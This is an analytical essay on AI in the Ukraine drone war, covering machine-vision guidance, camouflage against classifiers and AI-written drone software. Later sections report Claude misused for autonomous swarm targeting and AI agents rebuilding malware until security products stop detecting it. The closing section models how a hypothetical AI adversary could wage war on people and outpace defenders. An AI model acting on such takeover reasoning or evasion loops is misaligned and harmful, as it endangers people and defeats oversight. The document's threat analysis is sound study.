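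For machine vision, engineers add a camera and a small computer to the drone's usual electronics, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. The simplest software stores a patch of the image that stands out from its surroundings, finds the same patch in the next frame, and corrects the drone's course if the patch has moved off-centre. It does this without recognising what the object is. More advanced software uses a model trained on labelled pictures. It can distinguish a truck from a bush, so it is more likely to stay locked on in a cluttered scene. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, can identify up to 64 types of military target.

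Whether 500 metres is enough depends on where the jamming starts. In the earlier worked example, a small jammer's noise was as strong as a frequency-hopping signal at 3.2 kilometres from the jammer, but when a relay drone passed the signal on, this distance fell to 320 metres. Without the relay, a drone that needs its pilot until the last 500 metres might never reach the lock-on point, so terminal guidance works best alongside a good radio link.

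The software takes over steering from the pilot in the final seconds, when the picture is often at its worst and a small mistake means a miss. The pilot still has to find and choose the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found in March 2025 that AI did a great deal within single functions, such as tracking targets or analysing footage, but typically did not find, select and engage a target on its own.

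Other software lets one person direct several drones. The Ukrainian company Swarmer trained its system on data from more than 82,000 combat missions, and units typically use it to fly three to eight drones at once. Kostiuk and colleagues report that front-line soldiers remain cautious about larger groups, partly because the drones have to communicate with each other and the enemy can disrupt those links too.

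### Navigating by the ground below

A drone with visual navigation carries satellite pictures of its route. Its camera films roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and the software looks for the place in the stored pictures that matches best, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry, cited in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

Between matches, the drone estimates its position from its speed and direction, and the error grows. If the estimate drifts by 2 metres for every 100 metres flown, the drone will be 4 kilometres off after 200 kilometres. If it recognises a landmark every 10 kilometres, the error returns to near zero each time and stays below about 200 metres.

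Designers usually combine this method with others. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes the Ghost Dragon, a reconnaissance quadcopter that recognises landmarks and also receives signals from four satellite systems. It checks those signals against its onboard sensors, because a spoofer may try to make a drone crash by sending false signals that indicate it is much higher than it is. Kostiuk and colleagues found that such backups, including visual navigation, were uncommon in 2022 but present in nearly all new Ukrainian drone designs by 2025.

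With visual navigation, the pilot no longer has to find the way, but somebody has to prepare the pictures for each route. These pictures can go out of date when snow covers roads, rivers flood, or shelling destroys a village used as a landmark. Fog or darkness can also hide the ground from an ordinary camera.

### Claims about hit rates

The best-known hit rates come from one unnamed Ukrainian official, who told Reuters in July 2024 that ordinary FPV units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time and new pilots about 10 per cent. The official predicted a rate of about 80 per cent for AI-assisted drones, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

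If the prediction had come true, a unit would have needed an average of 1.25 drones per hit, compared with two or three for ordinary crews and ten for new pilots, so beginners would have gained the most. But the same hit rate would be less impressive if it counted only drones that lock on, rather than all drones launched. For example, if six in ten drones get close enough to lock on and eight in ten of those hit, only 48 per cent of the drones launched succeed.

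Nobody appears to have published an independent hit rate for 2025 or 2026. Newer evidence consists of individual accounts and figures for how many drones Ukraine uses. In November 2025 a pilot in the Kharkiv region, call sign "Mex", described hitting what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. He said there was "absolutely no way" the drone would have reached it without AI guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. Pilots tend to remember and retell their successes, so a story like this can't establish a hit rate.

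Stronger evidence comes from the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine began using in spring 2026. A defence source told Janes on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance. At a reported $6,000 each, the drones would have cost about $60 million. Ukraine would be unlikely to keep buying them at that rate if the guidance usually failed. However, the source did not say how many hit their targets.

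Sources disagree about how much the Hornet does without a person. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, says in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto targets as they find them. A spokesman for Brave1 says in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that a human always authorises the strike. Both can be true if the software proposes a target and an operator approves it, but the operator then needs a working link at that moment.

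### Debris piles, striped trucks and dummies

Some early systems lost their targets without enemy interference. Russia's Lancet-3 reportedly had trouble with its automatic lock-on in late 2023 and early 2024. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The cause is unknown. A tracker that relies only on contrast could make this mistake if the debris resembled the stored patch more closely than the vehicle did from a new angle.

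The institute found that both armies had enough trouble with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025 that they made more fibre-optic drones instead. With a cable, a human pilot could keep interpreting the picture.

An enemy can also cause such mistakes deliberately. Smoke hides a target from an ordinary camera, as the fogs of late 2025 did, but there is little public evidence of how often troops use it against machine vision. Changes to a target's appearance are better documented. In June 2026, a few months after the Hornet's arrival, photographs showed Russian trucks with black-and-white stripes like those on some First World War warships. Later photographs showed a swirling pattern.

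The stripes exploit the way a model learns. Engineers give it many labelled pictures, from which it learns which colours, textures and shapes go with each label. If nearly all the military trucks in the pictures are green, the model learns to associate green with military trucks. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the training pictures. Similarly, a model trained mostly on pictures of vehicles in summer fields may do badly when the same vehicles stand in snow under white covers.

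Engineers could make the software less strict, but this creates another problem on roads that soldiers share with civilians. Suppose that 100 military trucks and 900 civilian vehicles pass along a road:

| | Military trucks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the paint | 90 | 9 |
| After the paint, same settings | 40 | 9 |
| After the paint, looser settings | 80 | 90 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off. With the looser settings, an operator has to sort through 170 flagged vehicles instead of 99, and more than half of the 170 are civilian. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, says military models should be kept narrow for a similar reason, so that a model for military buses doesn't also pick out school buses.

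Paint does nothing against thermal cameras, and it makes a truck easier for a human pilot to notice, as Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) points out. Nobody has published loss rates for painted and unpainted trucks. Even for the original ships, a British study in 1918 had mixed results. Submarines attacked painted ships slightly more often, but a smaller share of those they torpedoed sank. The Hornet figures suggest that the new paint didn't defeat the guidance, since most strikes in roughly the three months after the first photographs still used AI. But most Russian trucks may not have had this paint.

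Russia had tried something similar in 2023, when it laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top.

Decoys give the software false targets to detect. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports that Russian troops have put mannequins in trenches. These could fool a pilot as well as a program. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, proposes deceiving the whole automated chain that detects and classifies targets. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that sells decoys, says he hasn't observed the effect on automated classifiers. He also accepts that a model will recognise a known fake once its training data includes enough confirmed examples. Until then,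 even a decoy that the other side eventually rejects may take up an analyst's time.

Faster targets pose a different problem. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) says that the guidance for one version of the P1-SUN interceptor came from more than 10,000 videos of other drones intercepting Shaheds, and that the interceptor now destroys them "nearly every time", but it gives no figures to support this. That claim concerns the propeller-driven Geran. A pilot meeting a jet-powered Geran-4 head-on may have only two seconds to react. Software can correct the course much faster than a person, but it must first recognise the target, and the interceptor must be able to turn sharply enough. Jet-powered drones look different, so videos of slower drones may be of limited help.

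### What it takes to retrain a model

Humphreys expects a model would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to recognise them, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again". Drawing boxes around the trucks and labelling them is probably the quick part of the work, since one person spending 30 seconds on each picture could label 5,000 in 42 hours.

Collecting the pictures is harder. A drone that films one truck for a minute records well over a thousand frames, but nearly all of them show the same truck in the same light. The engineers need different trucks, distances, angles and weather, so drones have to film the new pattern on many occasions. They can speed this up by using software to add stripes to old pictures, though they still have to check the result against real trucks.

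After retraining a model, developers have to check that it hasn't become worse at recognising ordinary trucks or more likely to flag civilian ones. The Fourth Law tests its drones every day. The head of its test team, call sign "Stab", says in Kakissis (2026), *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, that the team's main job is fitting the system to different kinds of drone. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that this takes so much effort because engineers have to tune each guidance module to one airframe, and units can't swap modules between models in the field. Engineers also have to choose between day and night cameras, and between programs for diving onto a vehicle and for chasing something in the air. Ukraine has more than 250 drone models, which multiplies this work.

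Distributing an update takes less labour if the drones already have suitable processors, because those without one need new hardware first. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, expects Ukraine to build more than seven million FPV drones in 2026, or about 580,000 a month. If all 580,000 had machine vision and needed a new model each month, and loading it took five minutes a drone, about 160 technicians each working 300 hours a month could do the work.

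Repainting a truck takes Russia far less work than countering the change takes Ukraine. A few soldiers can do the painting in an afternoon without knowing anything about AI. To respond, Ukraine needs reconnaissance flights, people to label the pictures, engineers, testers and technicians. But Ukraine can then put one retrained model onto thousands of drones, while Russia has to paint its trucks one at a time.

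### Ukraine opens its combat footage

On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian companies and allied countries could train AI models on the army's combat data. The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that a new platform would protect the sensitive data while supplying constantly updated collections of photographs and video. The defence ministry's innovation centre provides the platform, where users can train models without direct access to the underlying databases, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI*.

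Fedorov described the collection as millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* indicates how quickly it grows. The number of flights is probably a better measure of the data's variety than the number of frames, because frames from the same flight look alike.

The ministry has an AI centre called A1, but none of these accounts gives the number of people who label the footage. If each frame takes 30 seconds to label, a million frames would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for four people, and five million would take about 20 people a year to label. Frames with many vehicles take longer, and a second person often has to check the labels, but software can reduce the work by suggesting labels for people to correct.

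There is far more raw footage. The American firm Enabled Intelligence is to train AI on 500,000 hours of it, according to Hale (2026), *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. Watching it once at normal speed would take 250 people a full working year, so the firm will have to let software choose most of what people look at.

Allies want this footage because they can't film it themselves. In *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) say it gives Kyiv strategic leverage. That leverage should last as long as the war keeps changing how vehicles look and Ukraine keeps filming them. For example, an ally that copied the whole collection in March would have had no pictures of the striped trucks that appeared in June.

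Ukraine's own command system, DELTA, also uses the data. Danylo Tsvok, who heads A1, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that such a system should be able to justify the action it proposes. An explanation would help an officer catch a mistake, but somebody still has to read and judge it.

### From radio to perception

Trench Art, a newsletter, replies to Jajcay's criticism of FPV drones by arguing that AI terminal guidance has "largely solved" the jamming problem that frustrated him. It dates the large-scale change to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes. The thousands of Hornets and Mex's account support this view.

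Terminal guidance by machine vision has taken the last few hundred metres out of the jammers' reach, but the contest over links continues for the rest of the flight. Both armies still need links to search for targets, confirm them and direct drones between them. This helps explain why Ukraine's National Guard uses fibre-optic models for 70 per cent of its drones, and why SpaceX's speed limits mattered to Ukrainian drones behind Russian lines.

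Russia's trucks and Brave1's response are evidence that the two sides have also begun to compete over what machine vision can recognise. Brave1's spokesman said that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, though he wouldn't give details. The evidence covers only a few months, and no published figures show that either side's changes made much difference. Thermal cameras and better models may also make simple disguises useless. A truck has to stay roughly truck-shaped and its engine gets hot, so it is harder to disguise a truck than to change a radio frequency.

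Pilots and analysts still have a lot of work. Kostiuk and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI in this war was mainly a "process accelerator", which sorted footage and helped with steering while people made the decisions. Later reports mostly agree. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said in September that it was too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons and that operators would still be needed in the medium term. He warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians. When NPR visited The Fourth Law in October, a pilot still chose the target.

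President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027. Azhnyuk, who sells autonomous drones, argues that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions and Ukraine refused, because human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days. Removing the operator would save that time, but it would also remove the person who can immediately recognise a striped truck as a truck.

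## Experiments in which AI did part of the engineering

A drone's guidance software can follow a truck, but people have to retrain it when the truck's paint changes. Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told NPR that the AI on his drones is "very different" from the kind that runs in data centres and powers Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Models like Claude can write and correct software, which is part of a drone engineer's job. Researchers have trained much simpler programs to change radio channels or tactics without human help. Some of these experiments used real machines, and others used only simulations.

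### Choosing a radio channel

Technicians can need about a week to move a radio link to frequencies the enemy isn't jamming. In *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026) of the Kyiv Aviation Institute tested, only in simulation, whether a drone could learn to avoid a jammer by trial and error.

The drone can use 16 channels and chooses a new one for each packet of data. The opposing jammer can jam one channel at a time. It counts how often the drone has moved from each channel to each of the others, then jams the channel that has most often followed the current one. Engineers call this a first-order Markov jammer because it predicts each hop from the current channel alone.

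The drone chooses with a deep Q-network, a small neural network that estimates how good a score each channel is likely to bring. It usually takes the channel with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After every hop the simulation gives it a score and adjusts the estimates:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + bit error rate) − 2 (if jammed) + 0.02 × H

The bit error rate is the share of bits that arrive wrong, so the first term is close to 1 on a clean channel. H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the drone spreads its hops over the channels. With 16 channels, H can't exceed 2.77, so the bonus for variety is at most 0.06, far smaller than the penalty of 2 for being jammed.

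The drone avoided the jammer on 96.3 per cent of hops when the jamming was slightly stronger than the signal, and on 97.3 per cent when it was half as strong. By the end, it used all 16 channels almost equally often. Grekhov and colleagues conclude that the drone learned to hop at random, so the jammer could not predict its next channel.

Their own figures suggest a different explanation. A one-channel jammer would block a randomly hopping drone once in 16 hops on average, giving the drone a success rate of 93.75 per cent. The trained drone did better. The success rates at each stage of training appear to be cumulative, so 93 per cent after 600 hops means 42 jammed hops, and 96.86 per cent after 1,400 means 44. The jammer therefore blocked the drone only twice in those 800 hops, when it would have blocked a randomly hopping drone about 50 times.

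The drone had probably learned to avoid this particular jammer. A drone can use every channel equally often without hopping randomly, for example by running through channels 1 to 16 in order. A jammer with a different rule might quickly find the drone's pattern. Grekhov and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of jammer, and report no comparison with plain random hopping.

The simulation also leaves out the receiver. It counts a hop as successful whenever the drone and the jammer are on different channels. In an ordinary frequency-hopping link, the transmitter and receiver share a secret channel order, so the receiver can tune to the right channel. If the drone chooses channels as it goes, its choices have to be sent to the receiver, and the enemy may be able to jam those messages.

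Most of the related studies that Grekhov and colleagues review also used simulations. One exception is JaX, a 2023 system by Nguyen and Noubir that uses a neural network to detect powerful jammers and help a receiver cancel their noise. The researchers built a prototype with two antennas and tested it on real radio equipment. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the test did not include an enemy who changes the jammer in response.

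Both systems are limited to the radio they have. If the enemy learned to jam all 16 channels at once, the simulated drone could not respond, but a technician could fit a transmitter for another band.

### Attackers and defenders that learn together

In the channel experiment, the jammer updates its counts but never changes its method. In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) let both sides of a simple computer game develop new tactics. Four defenders stand at one end of a board 10 lanes wide and 30 squares deep. They can move sideways, shoot, heal themselves or use a special ability. The attacker sends units down the lanes and chooses their speed, health and weapons, using more energy for stronger units. The attacker wins if a unit crosses the board or any defender dies.

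Hill trained both sides at the same time for 500 games and compared them with players that acted at random. He repeated the training 100 times. Games lasted 83 steps on average after training, and 19 with the random players. The attacker learned to strike on both sides of the board at once, which it did in 94 per cent of games, and to send one unit close behind another in the same lane, which it did in 98 per cent. The defenders learned to spread out or gather in one lane, depending on the threat.

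Hill also writes that when one side stopped adapting, "the strategic evolution of the other quickly stalled". If this were true of drones, an army's engineers would need an active enemy to keep improving. But his experiment didn't test the claim, because he trained each side against an opponent that acted at random from the first game and never adapted. A proper test would train both sides, then freeze one and keep training the other. The side still learning might stop improving, or it might find the frozen side's weakness and win every game.

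The word "stalled" also understates the agents' ability, because attackers and defenders trained against random opponents both became much better at the game without needing the more elaborate tactics. The attackers used the two-sided attack in only 13.7 per cent of games, but they won in 14 steps on average, faster than random attackers. The defenders rarely coordinated, yet they survived for 216 steps, 11 times as long as random defenders.

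This is consistent with the history of the fibre-optic drone, which stayed effective for more than two years with little redesign. But the game is weak evidence about war because it leaves out most of the adaptive work. A new tactic is available in the next game without anyone having to build or distribute anything. The attacker also chooses from a fixed list of traits, so it can't come up with something new like the fibre-optic cable. Hill's graph of survival times rising and dipping, as in an arms race, is an illustration and doesn't plot data from a single run.

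### Writing software for a real machine

Language models can produce work that isn't on a preset list of options. Peter Burke, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, had several of them write a drone control station. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025) describes the program, which has about 10,000 lines, all written by AI. It shows the drone on a map and lets a pilot tell it to take off, fly to a point and return. The program ran on a small computer aboard the drone, and the pilot used it through a web browser.

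Burke still decided what the program should do, tried each version on the bench, pasted error messages back into the conversation and asked for fixes. When one model kept failing at a task, he switched to another. His first attempt ended when the conversation with Claude reached its maximum length. Later tools could handle more files, but a request to split the program into smaller parts produced many new bugs. He estimates that the project took about 100 hours of human time, much of it spent waiting for the models to answer.

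Burke compared the new control station with a similar one that his students had built over four years, in an estimated 2,000 hours. The resulting twentyfold saving is rough. He worked out the students' hours from their course credits, and they were learning as they went, whereas he had already seen one such station built and knew what to ask for. The students' station also had a database for managing many drones and a login system, which the new one lacked.

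The flight tests also exposed faults. In one test the drone's position on the map didn't update, and in another the drone didn't take off on command. In the final tests it took off, flew to a chosen point and came back without anyone touching the backup remote control. Burke flew the drone over a large empty field, never more than 100 metres from the laptop, and nobody tried to jam the link. Nobody had checked the code line by line, and Burke calls testing AI-written code an open problem.

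He also left the flight firmware alone. His drone ran ArduPilot, which has about a million lines of code, and he judged that the AI of summer 2025 could not write something similar. "Manuti", the technician in the Korsar battalion, adjusts firmware, where a mistake can make a drone uncontrollable.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is a better comparison of work with and without AI. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers into two teams, one with Claude and one without, and gave each team a day to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. None of the researchers had much experience with robots. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

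Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the information online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. That team was quicker at writing a program to steer the robot, although its program was harder to use. The team with Claude wrote nine times as much code, and some of it was a distraction.

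The study was small, with two teams and one day of work. All the participants used Claude daily in their jobs, so the team working without it may have been slower than people who had never relied on it.

In 2026 Anthropic's researchers repeated some of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and told it when to move on. They ran the test three times. Results for the four tasks that both human teams had finished were:

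| | Total time | Lines of code for all its work |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, August 2025 | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude, August 2025 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 without a team, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The model from August 2025 couldn't connect to the robot by itself, so this is a large change in less than a year. But the comparison is with beginners, who spent part of their time learning how the robot worked. An engineer who already knew the robot would have been faster than either team, and Ilie and colleagues don't give a time for one.

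Connecting to unfamiliar equipment is useful to an army with as many drone models as Ukraine's. The total saving depends on how much of the work is coding. If coding makes up a share *p* of a job that takes time *T*, and AI does that part *s* times as fast, the new time is:

*T* × (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

In the earlier example, adapting and testing one fix for 250 models took an engineer 500 working days. If half of that was coding and AI did it 19 times as fast, the job would still take 263 days. Even instant coding would only reduce it to 250. Adding test crews would then help more than a better AI model.

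Language models can also work for much longer than this without help. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It also reports that Claude found ways to train models to do better on tests of ten kinds of unwanted behaviour. In both cases a computer could score each attempt, by checking the proof or running the tests. But someone repairing a jammed drone may have to wait for a flight near the front to learn whether a change worked. In robotics, models that do well on short missions can still fail when they have to supervise a longer one.

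### Moving the machine

Opus 4.7 could find the beach ball but not fetch it. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to get it there. People using the handheld controller could fetch the ball after some practice, because they saw it drift off course and corrected their next move. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software, but they haven't shown it.

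A follow-up project by Burke found a similar gap between short and long missions. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) built a server that lets language models fly drones. In more than 1,000 simulated flights, eight of 11 models completed at least 90 per cent of the six flying missions in a standard set. Models from five companies then each flew a new mission on two real quadcopters, and all ten flights succeeded.

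In simulation, a fixed script with no language model completed a longer mission of almost 38 minutes. When a language model supervised the same mission, six of nine scored trials failed. Ramos Silva and Burke trace failures on longer missions partly to their own server. The full plan existed only in the model's record of the conversation. The server's reports covered only the current leg, but their wording seemed to describe the whole mission, and the models interpreted them that way.

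The two researchers noticed the failures, worked out the cause, changed the server and flew the affected trials again. This was a small adaptation cycle, and the AI flying the drone did none of the work. The experiment tested how well language models operate drones, so it provides little evidence about whether the models could have redesigned the server.

In these projects, AI worked with existing machines and was not asked to design new ones. Burke used an ordinary small drone with a standard flight controller, and both rounds of *Project Fetch* used a robot dog that anyone could buy. Anthropic warned in 2025 that controlling existing hardware is different from designing and improving new hardware. Someone has to build a new airframe or circuit from physical materials, so fixing a mistake can take weeks rather than just another prompt.

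### AI coding tools in wartime

Developers have also used Claude to work on weapons software. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that included six cases of software for conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The report covers only activity that the company detected and stopped, so it is a poor guide to how common such work is. It also doesn't show how much Ukrainian drone makers use AI coding tools.

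In one of the Russian cases, a small group of freelancers worked on software for a swarm of FPV drones from mid-May 2026. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* reports that they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test it. The software was meant to let the drones share information and pick their own targets, including people. It also covered terminal guidance, a way to locate enemy drone pilots, and low-level logic for the drones' programmable chips. The chip logic is the closest any of these projects came to AI-designed circuits, but the article gives no evidence that it ever ran on a drone.

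Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, but eight did only ordinary freelance work, so the ninth seems to have covered a range of engineering that would normally need several specialists. If the software was good, this suggests AI can save a lot of the labour of writing it.

LB.ua's *Росіяни використали Claude для створення системи автономного рою ударних дронів* (2026) says it is unclear whether the autonomous attack-drone swarm that Russian developers used Claude to create worked or ever flew in combat. Nobody outside the group is known to have checked. The developers had a simulator, and Anthropic could see at least part of their work with Claude. They claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and two state technology programmes, but Anthropic couldn't confirm this.

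A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code for several weapons. It then test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, The Next Web reports. The cause isn't public, but it could have been the AI's code, a badly made part or a mistake at the launch site. The group would have had to find out which before AI could help fix it.

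Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says models have become better at optimising the software on a drone or missile. A year ago they "just wouldn't be as good", he said in an interview carried in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). He gave no measurements, but the two rounds of *Project Fetch* show a similar improvement on simpler tasks.

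The most complete adaptation cycle run by AI comes from cyber-espionage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that broke into government and defence organisations, many of them Ukrainian. Security companies normally stop malicious software by learning to recognise it, and the attackers then have to write a new version. This group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its software. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the software until the product no longer recognised it, then prepared the new version for use. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

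In this case AI did nearly all of the adaptive work, from noticing a failure to preparing the replacement. Anthropic thinks capable attackers may now be able to change their software faster than defenders can learn to detect it, "at least in theory". But Anthropic doesn't say how long each cycle took or how often the new versions succeeded.

The task suited AI unusually well because the agents could check each new version against a security product and get a clear answer without risking anything. Copying the result also cost almost nothing. By contrast, a jammed drone may leave no clear record of what went wrong, and each test uses up a battery and perhaps the drone.

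The same group also spied on drone makers. It copied the mailboxes of at least two component manufacturers and stole the development software for a drone's vision system, which it spent several days taking apart. This revealed the system's parts and suppliers, and an unannounced product. If Russian engineers received the results, they could start work on a countermeasure before the product reached the front. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that analysis Claude did.

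### The seven steps

The table separates the espionage group's software from physical equipment because the evidence for the two differs so much. "Field" means use against a real opponent, and "laboratory" includes tests on real machines without an opponent. "Not shown" means none of these experiments or cases demonstrated the step.

| Step | Espionage software | Drones, radios and robots |
|---|---|---|
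| Notice that something has stopped working | Field | Laboratory: a neural network detected jammers on real radio equipment |
| Diagnose why | Field | Laboratory, for faults in code; not shown for a drone that an enemy has defeated |
| Design a change | Field | Laboratory, for control software; simulation only, for new tactics and learned channel choice; not shown for circuits or airframes that somebody built and tested |
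| Test it | Field | Laboratory: Opus 4.7 tried its own code on a robot dog while a person approved its commands; people ran Burke's flight tests |
| Build it in large numbers | Field, since copying is almost free | Not shown |
| Distribute it | Field: agents prepared new versions for use, and automated systems sent out the emails | Not shown |
| Train others to use it | Not shown | Not shown: a model wrote a manual for Burke's control station, but he doesn't report testing it on new users |

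## Whether an AI adversary could do the adaptive work

The Russian espionage group's AI agents could replace their own software, but nobody has yet shown AI building drones in large numbers or getting them to the front. An AI adversary, meaning a hypothetical AI system or group of systems that uses machine forces against people for its own purposes, would also need people or machines to do those jobs, and the people who do them now might stop.

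### The argument from human labour

The case that an AI adversary would fail for lack of labour has three premises:

- A machine force loses its effectiveness unless somebody keeps doing adaptive work on it.
- People do that work, and AI can't do it without them.
- An AI that makes war on people loses their labour.

If all this is true, the AI's force decays while the defenders go on adapting, and the defenders win by holding out.

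This also assumes that the defenders hold out, since a force that won in two weeks would never need a new radio frequency. In Ukraine, frequencies have stayed useful for about three months and the fibre-optic link for more than two and a half years, so a force with a well-chosen stock of drones could fight for some time before the machines needed redesigning. The stock might run out before then. Ukraine was using more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, and at that rate a million would last less than five months.

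### Wear and obsolescence

Machines also wear out when no enemy attacks them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems with no people to help them would have to "continuously battle entropy" to avoid powering down. They would have to repair and eventually replace the power stations, chips and buildings they depended on. The nets over Ukraine's roads are a small example, since snow tears them whether or not Russia attacks.

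In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy has always cut its output to zero. Tractors multiply what a farmer can grow, but they produce nothing without farmers. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can produce at least some output without people. "Parity" comes when losing the AI would slow a sector more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when the people only hinder the work.

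Barely adequate work by an AI would be less useful in war than in farming. A robot farm that grew a tenth of the usual wheat would still produce some food, but a drone workshop that took ten times as long as usual to change a frequency might finish after the enemy had jammed the new one too.

How quickly a force's machines become obsolete also depends on how much work its enemy does to counter them, which is why old drone models are still effective on the quiet sectors of the Ukrainian front. If an AI adversary's opponents could no longer run their workshops, its machines would stay useful for longer even if it did no adaptive work.

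### Hundreds of millions of engineers

The best-known reason to doubt that AI would need human engineers comes from Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumes an AI system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer, without assuming it is cleverer than people. He argues that training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained it could immediately run a great many copies.

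He estimates that training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. At that rate, 10³⁰ calculations would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. These figures come from older estimates for a system arriving around 2036. They could be wrong by a large factor without changing the conclusion much, since a thousandth as many copies would still amount to 300,000 engineers.

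Copies of an AI would suit the parts of adaptive work that people can already do at a desk. In the earlier example, one engineer needed 500 working days to adapt and test a fix for 250 drone models. With one copy working on each model, the job would take two days, provided there were 250 drones to test and people to prepare them. The copies would never have to explain a fix to each other in a group chat, and no single copy would be the only one that understood the firmware.

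An AI could also distribute updates much faster than technicians, who load files onto drones one at a time. With a working link to the whole fleet, it could update every drone at once. But the enemy may be jamming that link, and a faulty update would reach every drone as quickly as a good one. Copies of one model may also share the same weaknesses, so even a million of them could miss the same mistake.

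### A six-week cycle

Suppose an adaptation cycle takes six weeks. Two are digital work, such as diagnosis, design and coding, and four are physical work, such as flight tests, making parts, fitting them and driving the drones to the front. If AI makes the digital part *s* times as fast and the physical part *r* times as fast, the new cycle is:

cycle time in weeks = 2 ÷ *s* + 4 ÷ *r*

Making the digital part 100 times as fast shortens the whole cycle to 4.02 weeks, which is only about 1.5 times as fast as at the start. Halving the time for the physical part as well shortens the cycle to 2.02 weeks, about three times as fast as at the start. Doubling the digital speed again would then save less than two hours.

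The split between two weeks and four is invented, and the real split depends on what has to change. Halving the physical part is also a strong assumption. Better planning could shorten the wait for parts, but an engineer who needs to test a camera in fog would still have to wait for fog.

A faster cycle only helps if it is faster than the enemy's. Suppose the two sides take strict turns. The AI fields a new measure, the defenders spend one of their cycles finding a countermeasure, and the AI then spends one of its own cycles finding the next measure. The AI has the upper hand only while the defenders are working on their answer:

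AI's share of the time = defenders' cycle ÷ (AI's cycle + defenders' cycle)

| What has changed | AI's cycle | Defenders' cycle | AI has the upper hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 50% of the time |
| AI's digital work 100 times as fast | 4.02 | 6 | 60% |
| AI's physical work also halved | 2.02 | 6 | 75% |
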